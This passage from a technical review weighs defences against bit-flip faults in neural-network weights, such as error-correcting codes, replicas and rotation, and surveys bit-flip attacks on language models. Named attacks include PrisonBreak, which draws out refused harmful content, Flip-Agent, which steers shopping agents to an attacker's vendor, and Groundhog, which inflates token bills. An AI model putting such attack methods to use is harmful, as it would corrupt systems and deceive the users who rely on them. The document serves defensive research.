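A program can also apply a code to the weights itself, without special memory. In-place zero-space protection, a method from 2019, stores the check bits in bits that small weights don't need. In an 8-bit weight between −64 and 63, the top two bits are always equal, so the second is redundant. Training continues until at least seven weights in every group of eight are in this range. That frees seven bits, exactly enough to correct one flip and detect two among the group's 64 bits. When the program reads a small weight, it restores the missing bit by copying the top one. The method adds no storage, but it requires retraining and corrects only one flip per group.

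DeepNcode takes the opposite approach and makes each weight longer. Velčický and colleagues ran 7,500 attacks on unprotected networks and found that 71% of the altered 4-bit weights and 80% of the altered 8-bit weights had a flipped top bit. They therefore chose the code so that two numbers differing only in the top bit get codewords that differ in as many bits as possible. For example, 5 and −3 differ only in the top bit as ordinary 4-bit numbers, but the shortest code for 4-bit weights stores them as 0101110 and 1010001, which differ in all seven bits.

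| Weights | Bits per stored weight | Storage overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 7, 8 or 9 | 75%, 100% or 125% |
| 8-bit | 12, 13 or 14 | 50%, 62.5% or 75% |

The 12-bit code raised the average number of flips in a progressive bit search on an 8-bit ResNet-20 from 19 to 223. Across all the attacks and networks, the minimum number of flips rose by an average factor of 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit weights and 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit weights.

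These factors overstate the protection. Velčický and colleagues calculated them by taking the weight changes that attacks had made in unprotected networks and counting the bits that differ between the old and new codewords. They didn't attack the encoded networks. An attacker who knows the code can choose changes that need fewer flips. For example, changing 5 to −8 (stored as 1111111) takes three flips and does more damage than changing it to −3, which takes seven.

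Two flips are enough to turn 5 into −8 if the decoder repairs errors by choosing the nearest codeword, which is the weakness that Deep Neural Lesion used. Flipping two of those three bits gives 1111110, which is closer to the codeword for −8 than to the one for 5. A decoder that only detects errors, without repairing them, can catch any two flips in a weight, but the program then needs a clean copy from somewhere else.

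Velčický and colleagues argue that such an alarm could detect 100% of attacks if the decoder runs every few seconds, because Rowhammer needs longer than that to flip enough bits. They did not measure this rate. They also estimate that an attack on a 4-bit ResNet-20 takes 11 seconds, but they mistakenly multiplied about 36 flips by a speed of 0.31 flips per second. Dividing gives nearly two minutes. The mistake makes the defence look weaker than it is, but the speed comes from one older experiment, and bits in other modules may flip much faster.

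### Hiding check bits in the robust layers

*SANAI* uses a much stronger code without adding storage. It protects only some layers and stores their check bits inside the weights of the others.

To choose the layers, the defender flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. The defender then protects layers, starting with the most fragile, until they make up a set share of the model, typically 20% for CIFAR-10 networks and 40% for ImageNet networks. Within these layers, the code covers only the top three or four bits of each weight (the top bit planes), where a flip does the most harm.

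A codeword contains 48 data bits, taken from 16 weights if the code covers three bits of each, or from 12 weights if it covers four. The program calculates 88 check bits for them using a BCH code, which extends the Hamming code to correct several errors, so it can repair up to 12 flips. The underlying code needs only 77 check bits, so the other 11 are probably padding.

The check bits replace low-order bits in the robust layers, which *SANAI* calls carriers. In the simplest version, the program takes the exclusive-or of each check bit and a bit generated from a secret key, then writes the result into the lowest bit of a weight. If both bits are 1, the result is 0, and a weight of 5 (00000101) becomes 4 (00000100). The hidden bits look random to anyone without the key.

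The key also determines which weights share a codeword. Searches for harmful flips tend to select weights that are close together, so if neighbouring weights share a codeword, it can contain far more flips than the code can repair. Scattering each codeword's weights across the layer spreads the same flips over many codewords.

There is a limit to how much of a model the rest can protect. With three protected bits per weight, each protected weight needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits, and each carrier can hide five. If ρ is the protected share of the weights, the check bits fit only if

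5.5ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ),

which gives ρ ≤ 0.476. This is the ceiling of about 48% that the paper reports. With four protected bits per weight, the same calculation lowers it to about 41%. Past the ceiling, the remaining check bits have to go into the low-order bits of the protected layers themselves.

### Results at high error rates

According to the abstract, accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of bits flipped. The table covers six of the 13 combinations of image classifier and test in the main results.

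| Model and test | No flips | 6% flipped | 12% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.09% | 94.54% | 93.06% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.83% | 82.41% | 80.88% |
| MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 88.14% | 88.05% | 87.55% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 86.61% | 85.42% | 83.44% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.59% | 85.28% | 77.89% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.86% | 61.96% | 53.22% |

The claim holds at a 6% error rate, where none of the 13 lost more than 1.2 points. At 12%, eight lost 1.3 points or less, and the other five lost between about 2 and 10. An error rate of 12% is about 3,600 times the median in the DDR4 survey and 58 times the maximum, so the results are more relevant to chips that save power by running at very low voltage than to Rowhammer.

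Against attacks that search for the most damaging bits to flip, *SANAI* uses a lighter code that adds 32 check bits to every 96 data bits and repairs up to four flips per codeword. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, progressive bit search found 500 flips that cut accuracy to 10.1%. When neighbouring weights were grouped together, 22 codewords received more than four flips, including one that received 14, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When *SANAI* used its key to scatter the weights across codewords, the same 500 flips put no more than three in any codeword, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

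The search was not designed to avoid the protected 10% of the weights, and between 76% and 100% of its flips landed there. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the code repaired every codeword, but flips in unprotected layers still left accuracy at 1.5%. Compact networks also did badly on CIFAR-10, even with the stronger code. MobileNet-V2 recovered to 64.1% accuracy and EfficientNet-B0 only to 10.3%.

Most of the results with random flips also assume that flips occur only in the protected layers, never in the carriers. In the main ResNet-18 test on CIFAR-10, this keeps about 81% of the model free of flips. The paper describes the assumption as realistic for low voltage and Rowhammer, but weak cells can be anywhere in a memory module, and an attacker could target the carriers.

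One experiment dropped the assumption of clean carriers and flipped 12% of their bits too. ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy when the key scattered the check bits and 78.8% when they were stored in sequence. These figures are hard to explain because the decoder can repair at most 12 flips per codeword. At a 12% flip rate, a 136-bit codeword receives about 16 flips on average, and more than 80% of codewords should receive more than 12. The top bits of the carriers also have no protection. Until someone explains or repeats the result, the evidence for this method is much stronger with clean carriers than with faulty ones.

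### The comparison with E3-CODE

E3-CODE, another method from 2026, also hides check bits in the weights. It treats all layers and bit planes alike, keeps the check bits next to the data they protect and uses no key. Two of its designers also worked on SANAI, and according to the *SANAI* paper, E3-CODE works at error rates of up to 6%.

In tests where errors come in bursts, the stronger version, E3-CODE-H, kept an average of 94% of the original accuracy at 6%, while SANAI kept 97%. SANAI's lead comes mostly from compact networks, such as MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, where it kept 99.2% and E3-CODE-H kept 91.6%. E3-CODE-H did slightly better on ResNet-18 and also on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, where it kept 98.2% against SANAI's 97.2%.

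The two methods never ran on the same trained models. *SANAI* takes the E3-CODE figures from E3-CODE's own paper, where ResNet-18 started at 82.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% in *SANAI*. If the carriers also stayed free of errors in the burst tests, the comparison favours the newer method further, because E3-CODE's check bits are in the same places as the errors.

### What "no extra memory" uses up

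Hiding check bits in the weights makes them less precise. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. If five of its bits are used for checking, only eight values remain, 32 steps apart, and rounding to the nearest one can change the weight by up to 16 steps. *SANAI* puts the change at no more than one low-order step, which is correct for one hidden bit but not for five.

Even so, ResNet-50 kept 82.72% accuracy on ImageNet with 1% of its protected bits flipped, when nearly every carrier was full. If that result is right, the low-order bits of the robust layers hardly affect accuracy. An engineer could then store those layers at lower precision to shrink the model or make room for ordinary copies. The method adds no memory only compared with a model that was larger than necessary. A 4-bit model has little room for check bits, which would need about 70% of the model's bits, while the carriers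 have room for only 18%.

Decoding also takes time. In DeepNcode, decoding all the weights of a 4-bit ResNet-20 took 0.31 milliseconds and running the model took 0.83, so decoding for every input would add 37% to the running time. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding once every 1,000 runs instead. But the decoded weights then stay in memory between runs without protection from bit flips, and they take up space in addition to the encoded ones. Decoding one layer at a time into the processor's cache would avoid both problems, but it would add the full decoding time to every run.

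Specialised hardware doesn't remove the difficulty. SANAI built a circuit that corrects weights on their way to the processor, but rejected it because it needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file. When a block had one more flipped bit than the circuit could correct, the circuit also wrote wrong weights without raising an alarm in 47% of cases. SANAI instead uses a circuit that only detects damage and leaves the repair to software.

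The key is a new point of failure. With the wrong key and no bit flips, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.14% to 67.30%, because the decoder changed weights that had no errors. A flip in the stored key would presumably have the same effect, so the key has to be stored somewhere safer than DRAM. It also has to stay secret. In a test on a small language model, 1,300 errors aimed by an attacker who had the key ruined the output, while the same number without the key did no damage.

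Further training can overwrite the hidden bits, though this seems a minor problem. After ten epochs at ordinary learning rates, all the check bits in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were still readable. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 0.004% of them were wrong.

### Codes or copies for the 32-bit tensors

For a fair comparison, the table applies codes and copies to the same data, the 2.3 KB of 32-bit tensors in DS-CNN. It compares three replicas with the standard memory code and with the stronger code from *SANAI*, here with its check bits stored openly in ordinary memory. The percentages are the calculated chances that at least one bit is still wrong after repair, assuming that flips are independent and can also hit the copies and check bits.

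| | Three replicas | 8 check bits per 64 | 88 check bits per 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra storage | 4.6 KB | 0.3 KB | 4.2 KB |
| Wrong bit left, 33 flips per million | 0.006% | 0.08% | practically zero |
| Wrong bit left, 1,000 flips per million | 5.5% | 51% | practically zero |
| Wrong bit and no alarm, 1,000 per million | 5.5% | at most 1.7% | practically zero |

The standard code needs a sixteenth of the extra storage that bitwise voting does, but it leaves damage about 13 times as often at the lower fault rate. This is because it can't correct two flips in the same word, whereas a vote fails only if both flips hit the same bit in different copies. The code does detect every double flip, so if the program can then reload the tensor from flash, fewer wrong values go unnoticed than with voting.

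The standard code may also be harder to defeat with aimed flips than three replicas are, if the program stores the check bits beside the data. By the earlier estimate, an attacker who controls placement and has examined 1 GiB of a median module can corrupt a chosen bit in two of three replicas 97% of the time. To get past the code unnoticed, the attacker needs a page with at least three weak cells in the same 72 bits. For any one word, the chance of finding such a page is about 0.06% on the median module, but close to certain on the worst module in the survey. Forcing a reload with a double flip is much easier, with a chance of about 52% on the median module.

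The stronger code is in principle the better use of 4 KB, because it takes slightly less space than two extra copies and withstands far more random flips. But decoding a BCH code takes a small program with tables that memory faults can also corrupt, while a bitwise vote takes only five logic operations. For a region this small, three replicas are the reasonable choice on a device that can't pause. If the device can pause, the standard code with a reload is a good alternative.

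Codes save far more memory on the 8-bit weights. Adding eight check bits for every 64 bits of weights would take about 3.3 MB for ResNet-50, compared with 52 MB for two full copies, and would repair isolated bit flips without reloading the weights. An attack that searches for which bits to flip rarely needs two in the same word, so this code would force the attacker to find several weak memory cells for each weight.

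## Does copying scale to large language models?

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) showed in *SBFA* that a single bit flip can ruin a language model with eight billion weights, about 340 times as many as ResNet-50 has. They attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, knowing all the parameter values. For each weight, their search multiplies the slope of the loss by the largest change that one flip could make, then tries the 100 highest-scoring flips on the model. It rules out any flip that would push a weight outside the normal range of its layer, so a check on each layer's range would miss the damage. In a layer with weights between −1 and 1, for example, a flip could turn 0.5 into −0.5 but not into 32,768.

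When the search could use every stored parameter, one bit flip was enough to bring each of the seven models below chance on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a sentiment recognition test. An INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69% to 0% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. A score of zero suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. Each test had only 100 questions, and the paper reports the best of three searches, but losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

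Other attacks keep the model working while changing what it does. *SilentStriker* (2025) makes the answers wrong but leaves the text fluent, so users are slower to notice. Flip-Agent, the attack on shopping assistants described earlier, and *TFL* are both designed to produce particular outputs. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that gets a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse.

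A newer attack targets the router in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for every token (a word or part of a word). Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that a small group of experts largely controls when the model stops writing. Flipping bits in the router makes it pick those experts less often, so the model writes for longer and a customer who pays per token gets a larger bill. Switching those experts off directly made outputs 5,912% longer on average, which Lin and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the effect of the bit flips.

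| Attack | Target | Flips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA | seven models, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 1 | accuracy below chance |
| Deep Neural Lesion | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 sign bits | from 78% to 0% on 50 mathematics questions |
| PrisonBreak | several language models | fewer than 25 | harmful answers |
| SilentStriker | QwQ-32B in INT8 | 50 | accuracy below 10% |
| Flip-Agent | six models acting as shopping agents | up to 50 | attacker's vendor in over 90% of triggered requests |
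| Groundhog | mixture-of-experts models | selected router bits | output up to 87 times as long |

Most of these attackers need to know the parameter values. These are easier to get than in Abumandour's thesis, because many operators run language models that anyone can download. The defender of such a model has to assume a white-box attacker unless the operator has retrained it privately.

### Flips in GPU memory

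Large models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own DRAM. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on that memory. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card, and a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. By 2026, according to the news reports mentioned earlier, an attacker could use such flips to take over the whole machine.

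After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised users to switch on ECC, which repairs single bit flips. On the A6000, ECC takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow a model by up to 10%, according to the Toronto researchers. For an 8 GB model, 6.25% is about half a gigabyte, and ECC covers all of the model's data, including parts a list of sensitive parameters might miss. Where a card offers ECC, switching it on is a better first step than copying weights in software. Copies can still help on cards without ECC, or when a memory word has more flips than ECC can repair.

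### The GPT-2 trial and its successors

The thesis includes one experiment on a language model. Abumandour flipped 20 random bits in the high-precision parameters of a quantised GPT-2, then gave it a prompt. The output was meaningless in 32 of 50 trials. Two of the three printed examples are mostly exclamation marks, but the third is a fairly normal sentence about the US Treasury, which shows that a damaged model can still produce plausible text. With only 50 trials, the true rate of meaningless output could be from about 50% to 76%.

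Abumandour did not repeat the trial with three replicas, but the earlier formula for matching flips suggests that the vote would have worked. GPT-2's 432 KB of high-precision parameters contain 3.5 million bits, so 20 random flips across three replicas would hit the same bit in two of them in about one run in 28,000.

Abumandour and colleagues have since attacked four newer language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They flipped random bits in the normalisation weights and the biases of the attention layers, again without knowing any values. In at least 81.5% of runs on each model, accuracy on MMLU fell to chance within 64 flips, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. When they spread 64 flips over all the parameters instead, accuracy fell to chance in at most 12.5% of runs.

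The attack also worked with real Rowhammer flips in a desktop PC's main memory. With 16 vulnerable pages, an average of 64 to 67 flips landed in the targeted tensors each time a model was loaded, compared with fewer than 12 in the image classifiers. All four language models had a median accuracy of 25%, no better than guessing. None crashed, even with 128 pages, because their normalisation tensors fill whole pages, so most of the stray flips land inside those tensors.

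These tests did not include replicas either. With 128 pages, about 445 flips landed in Llama-3.2-3B. If that many flips fell at random across three replicas of its normalisation weights, the formula predicts a matching pair in about 1.2% of loads, and many of those pairs would be in harmless low-order bits. An attacker who could choose where each replica is stored would succeed much more often, as with smaller models.

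### Storage for eight billion weights

An INT8 model with eight billion weights takes up about 8 GB. Two extra copies of every weight add 16 GB, for a total of 24 GB. Reading all three copies could also cut generation speed to about a third when the model serves one user at a time. A language model normally reads nearly all of its weights for every token it generates, and in this setting memory speed usually limits how fast it runs.

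One percent of the model's 8 billion weights is 80 million, and two extra copies of each take 160 MB. If the chosen weights are scattered, the program must also store their addresses. A 32-bit address can distinguish only 4.3 billion positions, so each address takes at least 33 bits. The full list takes 330 MB, about twice as much as the copies. Storing the distance from each protected weight to the next instead reduces the list to about 88 MB.

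The last row of the table is for a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 65 normalisation vectors of 4,096 values each. Together they take 1.06 MB in 32-bit form.

| Parameters with three replicas | Extra copies | Addresses | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16 GB | none | 200% |
| Scattered 1%, full addresses | 160 MB | 330 MB | 6.1% |
| Scattered 1%, distances | 160 MB | 88 MB | 3.1% |
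| Normalisation weights | 2.1 MB | under 1 KB | 0.03% |

Even 490 MB is a modest addition to an 8 GB model, so storage doesn't rule out copying 1% of the weights. But 1% may not be enough. Galil and colleagues tested that share on image classifiers. The Flip-Agent attack still succeeded in over 90% of cases when the defender protected the 100 most critical bits.

### Is the fragile region still small?

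Abumandour's method suits language models even better than small networks when the flips are random. In the four newer models, the 8-bit weights hold more than 99.96% of the parameter bits, leaving less than 0.04% for the fragile tensors, compared with 0.3% in GPT-2. This share falls as layers get wider, as in the image classifiers, and many recent models also omit most biases.

But one flip in the 8-bit weights can be enough for an attacker who knows their values. Guo and colleagues repeated their search on INT8 models, excluding all floating-point tensors. One flip still brought accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took three to seven flips. Perfect copies of the normalisation weights and biases would not have prevented any of these attacks.

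For six of the seven models, the search found exactly two bit flips in the 8-bit weights that could each bring MMLU accuracy below chance. There may be more, since the search tries only about 100 candidates at a time, but the low number raises the possibility that the 8-bit weights have a small fragile region of their own.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, offer an explanation for where it might be. They traced one disastrous flip in each of three models and found that the damaged weight always multiplied an unusually large input. When a weight changes by Δw, the layer's output changes by

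Δy = x Δw,

where x is the weight's input. In one layer of OPT-125M, a single input channel reaches about 6, while most others stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip therefore does at least 30 times as much damage in a weight attached to that channel. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the damaged weight was attached to the channel with the largest peak in its layer.

All three channels were in the top 0.3% of their layers. A defender could copy every weight attached to the top 0.3% of channels in each layer, which would add 0.6%, or 48 MB, to an 8 GB model. The program would need to record only a few thousand channel numbers instead of millions of separate addresses. Nobody appears to have tested this, and three traced flips are weak evidence that it would work. An attacker who found those channels protected would try the next-highest ones.

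The routers of a mixture-of-experts model are another small region worth copying. Based on its dimensions, Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 12.6 million router weights, or 0.04% of the model. Two extra 16-bit copies would take 50 MB and should protect against isolated bit flips like those in the Groundhog attack, which does not account for copies.

### A scale for every block

The figure of 0.04% leaves out per-block scales, which are common in compressed language models. With only four bits per weight, one scale for a whole layer would be too coarse, so many formats divide the weights into small blocks and give each its own scale. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, defines several of these formats. One of them, Q4_0, stores 32 weights in 16 bytes and adds a 2-byte floating-point scale, so scales make up 2 of every 18 bytes, or 11.1%.

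The next table shows the layout of five block formats and the storage needed for two extra copies of the scales in a model with eight billion weights. MXFP4 is an industry standard that OpenAI used for its gpt-oss models. The scale data in Q4_K also includes an offset for each small group of weights.

| Format | Weights per block | Bytes per block | Share of scale data | Two extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
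| Q8_0 | 32 | 34 | 5.9% | 1.0 GB |
| Q6_K | 256 | 210 | 8.6% | 1.1 GB |
| Q4_K | 256 | 144 | 11.1% | 1.0 GB |
| Q4_0 | 32 | 18 | 11.1% | 1.0 GB |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 17 | 5.9% | 0.5 GB |

A bit flip in a scale changes the whole block. Suppose a Q4_0 block has a scale of 0.01, so that a stored 5 stands for a weight of 0.05. Flipping the scale's top exponent bit multiplies the scale by 65,536, so the weight becomes about 3,277 and the other 31 weights grow by the same factor.

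Random flips can also easily hit such a bit. One of the 144 bits in each Q4_0 block is the top exponent bit of the scale, so 64 random flips in the weights have a 36% chance of hitting at least one such bit. In Q8_0, the chance is 21%. Models in these formats may therefore be more sensitive to scattered flips than models with one scale per layer or channel, and their fragile region may be closer to 10% of the file than to 0.04%. This is an inference from the formats, and the published tests don't settle it.

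Abumandour and colleagues attacked Llama-3.2-3B in two of llama.cpp's formats, Q6_K and Q4_K_M, and reduced it to chance accuracy in 96% of runs with each. But they targeted the normalisation weights, so we can infer little about the scales from this result. Liu and Chen mention an attack called Flip-S, which corrupts scales, and report that existing ways of protecting critical bits were insufficient against it. That supports treating scales as dangerous, but it doesn't measure how often a random bit flip in a scale ruins a model.

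*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares bit flips in different parts of llama.cpp's model files. Flips in the parts that describe the file reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while flips in the tensors left it at 18% to 38%, depending on the type of layer. This breakdown groups scales with the weights they belong to.

The paper also claims that a remote Rowhammer attack cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0% with one bit flip. It reports 464.3 attacks per second. If each attack is one activation of a memory row, that is about 30 activations per 64-millisecond refresh period, far below the 4,800 needed on newer LPDDR4 chips. Either the rate measures something else or Rowhammer didn't cause the flip, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

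Copying all the scales would take about a gigabyte, but the program can probably remove much of the danger without copies. The top exponent bit of a Q8_0 scale is 1 only if the scale is at least 2, which would require the block to contain a weight of about 254 or more, far larger than normal weights. The bit should therefore always be 0, and the program can clear it before using the scale. A range check for each tensor would catch many of the other large changes. Smaller errors, such as a doubled scale, would remain, and an attacker could still exploit them if they affected enough blocks.

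### Spreading the damage instead

Rotated Robustness, Liu and Chen's defence, makes flips less harmful instead of repairing them. It mixes each layer's inputs so that no single weight multiplies a very large one, and changes the weights to match. If X is the matrix of inputs, W the weights and Q a rotation, the output is

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The defender calculates QᵀW once before deployment, and the program applies Q to the inputs while the model runs.

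The basic step of the rotation turns two inputs (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), and it changes the weights in the same way. Suppose the inputs are 6 and 0 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, which gives an output of 3. After rotation, both inputs are 4.24 and the weights are 0.42 and 0.28, so the output is still 3. Repeating the step spreads a large input more widely. Across 512 positions, an input of 6 contributes 6/√512, or 0.27, to each. If a bit flip changes the weight on that input by 1.28, the error is 7.7 without rotation. With rotation, the large input contributes only 0.34 to the error from a flip of the same size.

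Liu and Chen give the most thorough mixing to the channels with the largest inputs, which saves work on the others. For each input channel of each layer, the program stores a 4-byte position, a 1-byte mixing depth and a 1-byte sign. On four models, this increased storage by 0.097% to 0.584%, and the increase was smallest in the largest model. On an Nvidia H200, reading a prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer, and writing each token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer.

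In the random-fault tests, 300 of every million bits in the 8-bit weights were flipped, about nine times the median in the DDR4 survey. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is 15.7 million flips per trial. A model counted as having broken down if its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) exceeded 100. Undefended, Qwen2.5-7B broke down in 3.4% of 1,000 trials, and the other three models broke down in 0.1% or 0.2% of trials. With rotation, no model broke down in any trial, but this shows little for the other three models because they rarely broke down without it.

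The results are stronger against flips chosen by search. Progressive bit search broke eight undefended models with 2 to 18 flips each. Liu and Chen ran the search again on the rotated weights, so it could adapt to them. Six models withstood all 100 flips, and the other two lasted for 79 and 99. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on three question-answering tests stayed close to normal after 100 flips.

QuaRot, a general-purpose rotation designed to make quantisation more accurate, did almost as well as Liu and Chen's version on the larger models and took less storage. An operator who already uses that kind of quantisation may have much of this protection without adding anything. Liu and Chen's version did better on three small models, where QuaRot failed after 40 to 80 flips.

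Liu and Chen calculated how many bits an attacker who knows the rotation would have to flip to recreate the errors caused by the three disastrous flips they had traced. Each error originally took one flip, but with the rotation it takes between 1,906 and 12,197. That rules out reusing the old attack, but Liu and Chen acknowledge that it doesn't set a minimum number of flips for new ones. They also assume that attackers can flip only the 8-bit weights of linear layers.

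| | Three replicas of normalisation weights | Three replicas of a scattered 1% | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra storage | about 0.03% | 3.1% to 6.1% | 0.10% to 0.58% |
| Delay on a language model | not measured | not measured | 5% to 14% for prompts, 0.5% to 10% per token |
| Effect on a flip | repairs it | repairs it | leaves it, with less harm |
| Main gap | all 8-bit weights | the other 99% of weights | normalisation weights, embeddings, scales |

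Rotation and copying protect different parts of the model. Rotation can't protect the normalisation weights, because they multiply each channel separately and mixing the channels first would change the result. Abumandour and colleagues attack these weights, and three replicas of them take only about 2 MB in an eight-billion-weight model. The rotation's settings also need copies, since a bit flip in a stored position would send an input to the wrong weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, two extra copies of the settings would take about 13 MB. Nobody has tested rotation and copying together, and the combination would still need a separate check on the scales.

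Liu and Chen's measurements also weaken the case for checksums on large models. Their GPU version of RADAR, the two-bit checksum, added 4.4% to Qwen2.5-7B's prompt-processing time but 123% to the time to generate each token. It also failed in every random-fault trial. At the flip rate in those trials, a group of 512 weights receives 1.2 flips on average, so RADAR sets a large part of the model to zero. Checking a hash at regular intervals would avoid most of the delay, but an attacker could then corrupt the tokens generated between checks.
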